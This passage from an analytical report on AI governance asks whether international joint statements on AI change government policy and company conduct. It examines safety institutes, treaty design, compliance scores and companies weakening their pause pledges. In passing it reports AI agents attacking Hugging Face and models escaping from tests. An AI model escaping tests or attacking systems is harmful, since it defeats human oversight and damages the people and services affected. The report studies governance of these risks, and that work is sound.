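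Speed is the easiest reason to confirm. Leaders launched the Call for Control about two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Paris Call followed seven weeks later. The EU took 20 months to move from signing the Framework Convention to ratifying it. Before ratifying, it needed the consent of the European Parliament, which voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The longer process let elected members debate and vote on the Convention, whereas no parliament had to approve either of the autumn calls.

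Ratification is a bigger obstacle in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. But presidents make most of their binding international agreements by other routes, often on their own authority, so the Senate rule cannot fully explain why an administration would choose a non-binding text on AI. A president who dislikes regulation may not want a binding obligation even if it would be easy to approve.

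*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that when governments do not know how a problem will develop, they may prefer a loose agreement that lets them learn before they accept burdensome duties. This argument is strong for AI testing. If governments had written one method of measuring dangerous capabilities into a treaty in 2023, developers might now be following an outdated test to comply with the law. Under the Paris Call, governments can develop common tests first and decide later whether to make any of them compulsory.

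A treaty can allow its technical rules to change without a new round of ratification, so the wish for easy revision is a weaker reason to choose a joint statement than it seems. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can vote to phase out a listed chemical faster. An AI treaty could put its tests in an annex and let the parties change them by a similar procedure. Each government would still have to trust the others not to use that procedure to add duties it had never accepted.

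Abbott and Snidal also described legal strength in terms of three features: obligation, precision and delegation (whether governments hand powers to a court or other body). Looking at each feature separately reveals differences that the labels "hard" and "soft" hide. Once in force, the Framework Convention will be strong on obligation but fairly imprecise, with little delegation. The Paris Call creates no legal obligation and delegates nothing, but a few of its promises are precise enough to check.

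### Deep promises without legal force

*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth, and both from monitoring and enforcement. An agreement is deep if it requires governments to do much more than they would have done without it. A political pledge may therefore call for a major change while a treaty only requires governments to continue what they already do.

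Arms control has examples of both non-binding and binding commitments. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, each promised to withdraw large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty on these weapons and arranged no inspections. The two sides withdrew thousands, though American officials later could not confirm that Russia had done everything promised. The Soviet Union was legally bound by the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Legal form made little difference in that case because the convention has no inspections.

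Governments have so far promised little in their joint statements on AI, which are non-binding, so making the statements binding would not achieve much by itself. If the Call for Control became a treaty, governments would only have a legal duty to "explore" an institution. The Paris Call's promise on shutdown is more demanding. If it became law and outside inspectors could test the shutdown mechanisms, companies would have to spend money and give those inspectors access.

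### The case for binding rules with verification

The argument for a binding agreement on AI rests mainly on competition. Suppose two developers could each delay a model by three months to improve its containment. Both would be safer if both waited, but either could gain customers by releasing first. A rival's promise to wait is of little use to a developer that cannot check whether the rival is keeping it. Inspections let each developer check, and legal penalties reduce the gain from cheating. The same reasoning applies to governments that fear falling behind in military or economic power.

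This case is strongest for testing and containment, because a failure at one company can hurt people who never used its product. Governments also do not need to predict how AI will develop before they require companies to report a break-in, preserve the records and admit investigators. Uncertainty about AI's development therefore justifies loose agreements on capability tests, but it is a poor reason to leave incident reporting voluntary.

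The case for a binding agreement is weaker for a general limit on dangerous capabilities, because governments still have no tests for these capabilities that they all accept. Inspectors could not tell from counting the chips in a data centre whether a company had hidden a more capable model. If governments adopted a binding limit before they had such tests, some would probably accuse each other of cheating, and nobody would have the evidence to settle the dispute.

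A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so a frontier AI treaty would achieve little without the United States and China. It would be more realistic to ask them first for a binding duty to report incidents than for a limit on capabilities, though even their voluntary incident channel was not working in mid-November.

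## Do joint statements change national policy?

Joint statements have probably helped governments set up shared bodies and compare their methods of testing AI. There is much less evidence that they lead to national laws. In both cases, governments often commit to what they already plan to do, so a statement may not have caused the policy that follows it.

Britain's safety institute shows how easily a national policy can be wrongly credited to a joint statement from the same year. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. It grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that his government had set up earlier that year. The summit may have hurried the announcement, since a host government wants something to present, but the summit's declaration cannot have been the reason for it.

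### What would count as evidence

Political scientists have the same difficulty with treaties. An earlier study had found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions mostly obeyed it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that those countries were largely the ones already prepared to comply, and that much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. The problem may be worse for statements on AI, because governments write the text themselves and can fit their promises to existing plans.

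An official document that cites a joint statement as a reason for a policy is useful evidence that the statement had an effect, but weak by itself, because officials like to cite international texts in support of decisions they had already made. Dates can rule out a statement as the cause of a policy, as they do for the British institute, but cannot prove that it mattered. New funding is more convincing evidence than a new name, particularly if the finance ministry had not already set the money aside.

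The best test would compare governments that signed a statement with similar ones that did not. Suppose two countries have AI industries of the same size, and only one signs a promise to test models. If both hire twenty testers the next year, the signature probably made little difference. This comparison is hard to make for the Bletchley Declaration, because nearly every country with a large AI industry signed it.

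### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest result of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report. On the summit's second day, Britain announced as chair that the participating countries would support a review, led by Yoshua Bengio, of research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain announced this in a separate chair's statement, so the report should be credited to the summit more than to the declaration.

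Bengio's team published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the final version to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January. A second edition came out in February 2026, before the summit in New Delhi.

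Bengio and his colleagues could have reviewed the research without a summit, but dozens of governments would probably not have nominated advisers for the review. Britain also provided the secretariat, so the project did not need money from each of the 28 governments. This is good evidence that a summit can create a lasting project when one government is willing to run it.

It is harder to show that the report changed any country's policy. The experts deliberately made no policy recommendations, so ministers had none to follow or reject. Kyle began his letter with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, then turned to the report. He was informing the committee, and in the part of the letter that introduces the findings, he announced no new rule in response to them.

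### Safety institutes and their network

The American institute has a similar history to the British one. The Biden administration announced it at the Bletchley summit, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. The order had taken months to prepare, so the summit influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision to create the institute.

Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up institutes during 2024. These fit the claim better because they came after Bletchley, though officials in each country could also have copied Britain. Australia signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 but had no institute a year later. Campaigners used the declaration to argue that the government had failed to keep its word, although the text promised very little about such institutes. The government announced an institute in November 2025, but the campaign may not have caused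 this.

India and China also set up AI safety bodies early in 2025, without joining the others' network. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so their actions do not show what a government that signed nothing would have done.

The network has a clearer link to a joint statement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after leaders at Seoul issued a statement of intent on safety science. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nine of them are among the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, are represented through the EU. Kenya, the tenth member, signed only the ministers' statement. This overlap suggests that the Seoul text and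 the network were parts of one plan, but it does not show that the text persuaded any government to join.

### What the institutes tested together

In the network's first joint test, a modest exercise in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the three institutes' experts met weekly and recorded choices that could affect the scores, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be. They also ran the tests on two software platforms.

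None of these tests measured a dangerous ability. They were sensible choices for a trial, because researchers already know roughly how models perform on them, so an odd result is probably due to the method. But Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the institutes could test the model without special access. The trial therefore did not show whether they could work together on an unreleased model, which is harder and more useful.

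Members next looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages, since a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led this exercise with institutes and other official bodies from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Australia also contributed, so the United States is the only member missing from that account, although it later took part in other work. The network has since agreed on a list of good practices for automated tests, along with questions its members have not settled. An American agency published the list, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

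The title of that notice uses the network's new name, which members adopted to drop "safety" after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became the coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reproduced the official explanation, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also referred to the pace of AI development. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* noted. The new name probably made the network easier for the Trump administration to support. All ten members stayed, and they met again in Seoul in 2026 alongside a large machine learning conference.

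Membership did not guarantee access to models, however. The United States, a fellow member, blocked early access for the British institute, which led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC, citing the Telegraph, attributed the end of the block to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He may have mentioned the Seoul texts, but there is no sign in the public accounts that a joint statement was decisive.

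### The American institute under a new president

The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but this did little to keep its policy in place after the 2024 election. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness. The following month, the administration complained in its AI Action Plan that international bodies, including the G7, had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct". The United States had agreed to such a code in the Hiroshima process less than two years earlier.

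The US standards agency, NIST, then renamed the consortium of companies and researchers that had supported the institute. MeriTalk's *NIST renames AI consortium, seeks new members* reports that the consortium will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote American AI. The institute's name changed again in 2026 and now includes "super intelligence", a term from the order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

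Yet the administration kept the institute and now relies on it. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the institute is part of the government's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. A White House official said that three of its senior staff would move closer to where AI decisions are made. The administration probably found testing useful for its own purposes, and an institute with technical staff can survive a change of government more easily than the policy that created it. The earlier statements cannot be the reason it kept the institute, since it disliked much of what they stood for.

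### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The ministers' plan at Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk is the easiest promise to track because it had a date, the Paris summit of February 2025. At the time, the UK government described the plan as the first agreement between countries to create shared thresholds for developing and deploying frontier AI.

Some work did follow. The OECD consulted the public on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, members of the institutes' network agreed on general principles for assessing risk, including that assessments should be reproducible and use transparent methods. These principles help different institutes measure the same thing, but they do not define what result would be too dangerous.

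The governments at Paris published no thresholds and did not publicly explain why they missed the date. No group of them seems to have proposed any thresholds since. The difficulty of the technical problem, the new government in the United States, and France's wish for a summit about investment and adoption could all have contributed. Nobody had the job of reporting on progress, so ministers did not have to say which of these mattered.

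In November 2026, two and a half years after making the promise at Seoul, Britain still had not defined acceptable harm or risk thresholds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, puts these missing definitions first among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that companies apply different thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants ministers to set the limits.

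### How researchers score summit promises

The most systematic evidence comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has judged members' compliance with summit promises for decades. Its analysts choose some of the commitments from each summit and look for relevant actions by each member. They give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

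percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gave seven of the eight members, counting the EU, +1 for full compliance with a promise about AI in the workplace, and gave France 0 for partial compliance. The average of 0.875 converts to 94%. This percentage is easy to misread, because a group would score 50% if every member complied only partly and none fully kept its promise.

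G7 compliance averages 78% across all subjects and 74% on digital subjects including AI, according to *G7 France*, a volume published for the Évian summit. The 74% is based on 22 commitments and is hard to reconcile with the annual figures given beside it. The lowest annual figure is 72%, and the six commitments from 2025 averaged 83%. If those six are among the 22, the other sixteen must average about 71%, which is lower than any of the annual figures. The two calculations may use different sets of commitments, so the comparison with other subjects is unreliable.

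No published average seems to exist for AI alone, but the individual scores are high. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave all eight members 100% on their 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". A government already funding AI research could hardly fail, because the leaders had worded the promise to cover work already under way and the scoring counted it.

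The G20 results have the same weakness. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all 20 members, including Russia and China, a score of 100% on a promise to promote international cooperation and further discussion on governing AI. The Bletchley summit was two months after the promise, so a government could have helped to meet this vague commitment by signing another vague statement there.

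George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a more general explanation for scores like these in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply well with agreements because the agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. A score of 60% on a demanding promise could therefore reflect more change than 100% on an easy one.

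The scores also depend on which commitments the analysts choose to assess. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 33 technology commitments from the 2024 summit and 70 from 2025, most of them on AI. The analysts have assessed only 22 in the whole history of the G7's digital work. The AI commitment they scored for 2024 concerned inclusion and equal opportunities at work, so a high score is not evidence of action on severe risk.

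The studies are still useful as a record of what governments did. The Research Group also publishes low scores, which journalists can ask ministers about. But its analysts measure whether an action matches a promise. To show that the promise caused the action, they would need some estimate of what the same government would have done without the promise.

### Traces of the statements in law

The closest match between a joint statement and a law is in the EU's AI Act. Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, refers to "international approaches" that have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, a danger listed in the G7's Hiroshima code. The drafters did not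 name either text, but they very probably consulted both.

Bletchley gave legislators wording for rules that they were already negotiating. EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit, but the European Parliament had voted in June for rules on foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models. A recital imposes no duties by itself, although courts can use it to interpret the articles that do.

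The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act required the officials in charge of the code to take "international approaches" into account. Bengio, who led the report commissioned at Bletchley, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. His ideas could have shaped it without anyone citing a declaration, so counting citations may miss some of the summits' influence.

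American state law is weaker evidence that joint statements change policy. On 18 November 2026, nine days after governments and companies signed the Paris Call, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published proposals on several of the same subjects. Companies would have to accept independent testing at every stage of development, report more incidents and build verified ways of shutting models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

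Newsom had ordered the work in September, before the Paris Call, so the call did not prompt it. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), his office justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests, and the federal government's decision to let companies police themselves. Neither California nor the United States had signed either call. The proposals nevertheless go further than anything the signatories promised, because the state could compel a company that refused. The same incidents probably prompted both the calls and the proposals. There may also be some influence through people such as Newsom's adviser Rob Reich of Stanford University, who had been a senior adviser to the American safety institute.

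### Britain's missing bill

If signing joint statements reliably led to law, Britain would be one of the first countries to pass one. It hosted the Bletchley summit, co-hosted the Seoul summit and runs the best-funded government AI safety institute. The Labour Party, which won the July 2024 election, had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

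Ministers then kept putting off the bill. In an answer in January 2026, Narayan declined to give a date for it, saying the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When peers raised AI legislation in July, a minister pointed instead to a bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the government's list still had no frontier AI bill. Ministers also refused to support a backbench proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were exploring narrower measures on national security. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead the world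 on AI rules but could not agree on how far they should go.

On 19 October the UK government proposed the nearest thing to a new law, an amendment to a wider cyber security bill. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Much of the detail would come later, through secondary legislation and consultation with industry. Jack Miller, in the opinion piece *Cyber security*, says the amendment lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies would report near misses only voluntarily. Miller's company sells protection against misbehaving agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but the limit he describes is important. Smith (2026), in *Britain is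 quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

The quoted phrase resembles the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted AI to stay under human "direction, oversight and control". But Britain had not signed the Call, and Miller says the clause is widely attributed to the attack on Hugging Face. This is the same difficulty as in California. An alarming incident can produce a joint statement and a law within weeks of each other, and their wording will be similar because both describe the same event.

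*Guardrails for growth* went much further, calling for an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training or block a release.

### How strong the evidence is

| Effect | Best evidence | Main doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| New institutions | Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley; Australian campaigners cited the Seoul Declaration | Britain and the United States had planned their institutes before Bletchley | Strong for the report, moderate for the institutes |
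| Shared testing | The network followed a statement of intent and has nearly the same members | The institutes may have cooperated anyway, and cannot count on access to new models | Fairly strong that the statements helped, weak that the tests changed any policy |
| Binding law | The EU used Bletchley's wording in the AI Act | The EU was already writing the Act, Britain has no frontier AI law, and California acted without signing | Weak |

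The institutes may still affect law indirectly, by changing what ministers believe. When Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, he told MPs that Britain's institute thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was not certain. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street said he had asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. If a bill follows, that letter may be better evidence of the bill's origins than any declaration Britain has signed.

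## Do joint statements change what AI companies do?

Joint statements have probably pushed some AI companies to publish safety policies sooner. There is much less evidence that they restrain a company once a promise becomes inconvenient. The best test is the pledge that 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, because it had a deadline and several groups have checked the results. Four of the largest developers that signed it have since weakened or dropped promises to pause.

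### How a statement could influence a company

A joint statement can influence a company most directly when the company itself signs, because its staff, customers and critics can then quote the commitment back to it. Most of the evidence for this comes from the Seoul pledge. The developers' promises in the Paris Call are too recent to test.

Reputation can also affect companies that signed nothing. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades nine developers on 37 indicators, including whether they signed the Seoul pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, though he has an interest in believing that his index works. Five of the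 nine companies completed the survey, but doing so takes little effort.

A company may also follow a voluntary text because it expects a law on the same subject. The evidence for this is fairly good. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But a company that does this is responding to the law, so the joint statement matters only if it helped shape the law.

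Customers and insurers could also put pressure on AI companies. A hospital might refuse to buy a model from a developer with no safety policy, and an insurer might charge that developer more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggest that businesses building on a model could use such policies to judge the liability they might inherit. There appears to be no public example of a contract or an insurance premium that depended on a joint statement.

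Finally, a court or regulator could use a statement to help define the standard of care, the caution that the law expects of a reasonable company. If most leading developers test for biological weapons risk before release, a victim's lawyer could argue that a developer who skipped the test was negligent. Common practice does not settle such cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), American judges held a tugboat owner liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugs carried them. No court seems to have relied on a joint statement about AI in this way. The Seoul pledge has little bearing on the wrongful-death suits that families have brought against companies such as OpenAI and Google, because those suits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, not catastrophic misuse.

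### What the companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the companies' pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The signatories came from North America, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

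A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and handling dangerous capabilities. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. Suppose a company decides that it will not accept a model that can guide an amateur through making a known pathogen. If tests show that its model can do this, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers, and tests again. If the safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, it may release the model. If no safeguards can do so, it must stop, because the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in that situation.

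That is a much stronger promise than governments made at the same summit. But each company chooses its own threshold, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. They did not appoint anyone to judge whether a change was consistent with the pledge.

Companies already had an uneven record of keeping summit promises. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute the promised access.

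### Who published a framework

Some of the frameworks cannot be credited to the Seoul summit. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The list dates Anthropic's first framework to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to May 2024, the month of the summit.

The companies that published next are better evidence that the pledge worked. METR compared only those three frameworks in August 2024, but in March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve. Meta published on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February, both within a week of the Paris summit. It is hard to think of another reason for that timing, since the EU's code of practice was not finished until July and California did not pass its law on frontier AI until September. The companies may have expected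 such laws, but that would not explain why they published in the same week.

Four more organisations joined the pledge after Seoul, making 20. The table combines the original list of signatories with the record in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
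| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve companies in December 2025 as in March. No signatory that missed the deadline had caught up by December, so the pledge seems to have stopped influencing them after the summit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so it may have written one without publishing it.

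Counting frameworks makes the companies look better than they should, because a short or vague framework counts as much as a good one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that graded the original 16 companies just after the deadline, gave six an F and found that ten had failed to meet at least one part of the pledge. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the same tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. Readers who saw only the UN summary might not realise that a company could be listed as fully meeting the commitments with a grade of C.

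### What the frameworks require

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected, because a practice little more than two years old is being judged by the standards of industries like nuclear power. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 51%, nearly three times the median.

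The frameworks are weakest in the parts the Seoul pledge depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many described their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no measurements, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had exceeded them. Companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers scored documents, not conduct, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires.

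At Seoul, the companies promised to set conditions for halting both the development and the release of a model. According to METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting release in December 2025, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute did not grade G42 or Microsoft, and some of the changes may predate METR's count. Even so, very few of the 20 signatories still have a framework that clearly matches the strongest sentence they signed. Axios noted that several of the seven reviewers for the institute's index are well known for their concern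 about advanced AI, so the index was not neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing successive versions of the frameworks.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published no detailed information on its safety tests for more than a month, according to TIME. In April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and under the G7's Hiroshima code in 2024. Google had also signed the Seoul pledge by then, so it failed to publish a report on time despite three overlapping promises.

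In July, a British parliamentarian asked ministers whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was talking to every major developer (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, published their open letter. The parliamentarians objected to the delay, to a "minimal" report that said little about outside evaluation, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the AI Security Institute had tested the model. Signatories include the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti and the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne, who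 seldom agree (PauseAI UK, 2025). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if companies treated such commitments as optional.

Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too.

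The parliamentarians' complaint about the delay was weaker than they suggested. The companies promised at Seoul to be open about how they carried out the pledge, but they set no date for publishing test results and made an exception for sensitive commercial information. Google could therefore publish late by any ordinary standard without breaking the pledge. The complaint about outside testers was stronger, because the signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and others take part in assessing their models. Google gave no such explanation until five months after the release, and its statement did not specify when the institute had tested the model or what it had found.

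Public pressure therefore got Google to disclose one fact that the pledge alone had not. The 60 parliamentarians were harder for Google to ignore because Google DeepMind is based in London. In the 2026 index, Google got a B- for sharing information, well above Meta's D+ and xAI's D, but no comparable group of politicians seems to have written to Meta or xAI.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally included a promise to stop if the company could not make its models safe enough. On 24 February 2026 the company adopted a third version, which dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

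Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its introduction that the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the rest carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* reports that the company also added new duties to publish regular risk reports, submit them to outside experts and maintain a public plan for its safety work.

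The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors. A pledge to pause was valuable because the company would lose something by keeping it. Anthropic may have hoped that rivals would copy the promise or that governments would make it compulsory. By 2026, neither had happened to the extent Anthropic needed.

It is harder to decide whether the change broke the Seoul pledge. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, as the pledge requires when a company's approach evolves. But the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, with no exception for those facing strong competitors. Adding one looks more like changing the promise than finding a new way to keep it.

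The change did little harm to Anthropic's reputation. The Future of Life Institute criticised it and told the company to reverse it, but still ranked Anthropic first overall, with a C+, and first for its safety framework. A ranking that compares companies with one another will always put one first, even if all of them are getting worse.

The institute also found that Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of slowing or pausing, provided several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. No company has offered to go first. If each waits for the others, only an agreement between governments could bring about a pause, and governments have not negotiated one.

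### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 governments have relied on reporting instead of thresholds. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire in which any organisation that develops advanced AI can describe how it follows the Hiroshima code of conduct. About 20 organisations answered in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, as well as much smaller businesses whose AI is far less advanced.

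The organisations answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. A company can write that it tests its models with outside experts without saying how long the experts had or what they found.

In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD reviewed the first answers. Organisations described a wide range of methods, from technical tests and deliberate attacks on their own models to consultation with outsiders. The organisations using tools to mark AI-generated content were mostly larger technology companies. The answers are useful to a small developer that wants to see what others do, but they are poor evidence of the code's effect, because the organisations chose to take part and mostly described what they were already doing. A second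 or third round of answers to the same questions would be more informative, because readers could see whether a company had changed its practices or only how it described them.

Companies have a mild reason to take part, since the Future of Life Institute counts participation when it grades them. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies have not signed the G7 code the way they sign some national pledges. A critic who can show that a company's report lacks detail may therefore still struggle to show that the company broke a commitment.

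### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most careful study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, model weight security, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on major problems such as climate change.

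The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers doubt that signing two months earlier explains the gap and think that the early signatories' ordinary business was closer to the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect the kind of business each company already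 did.

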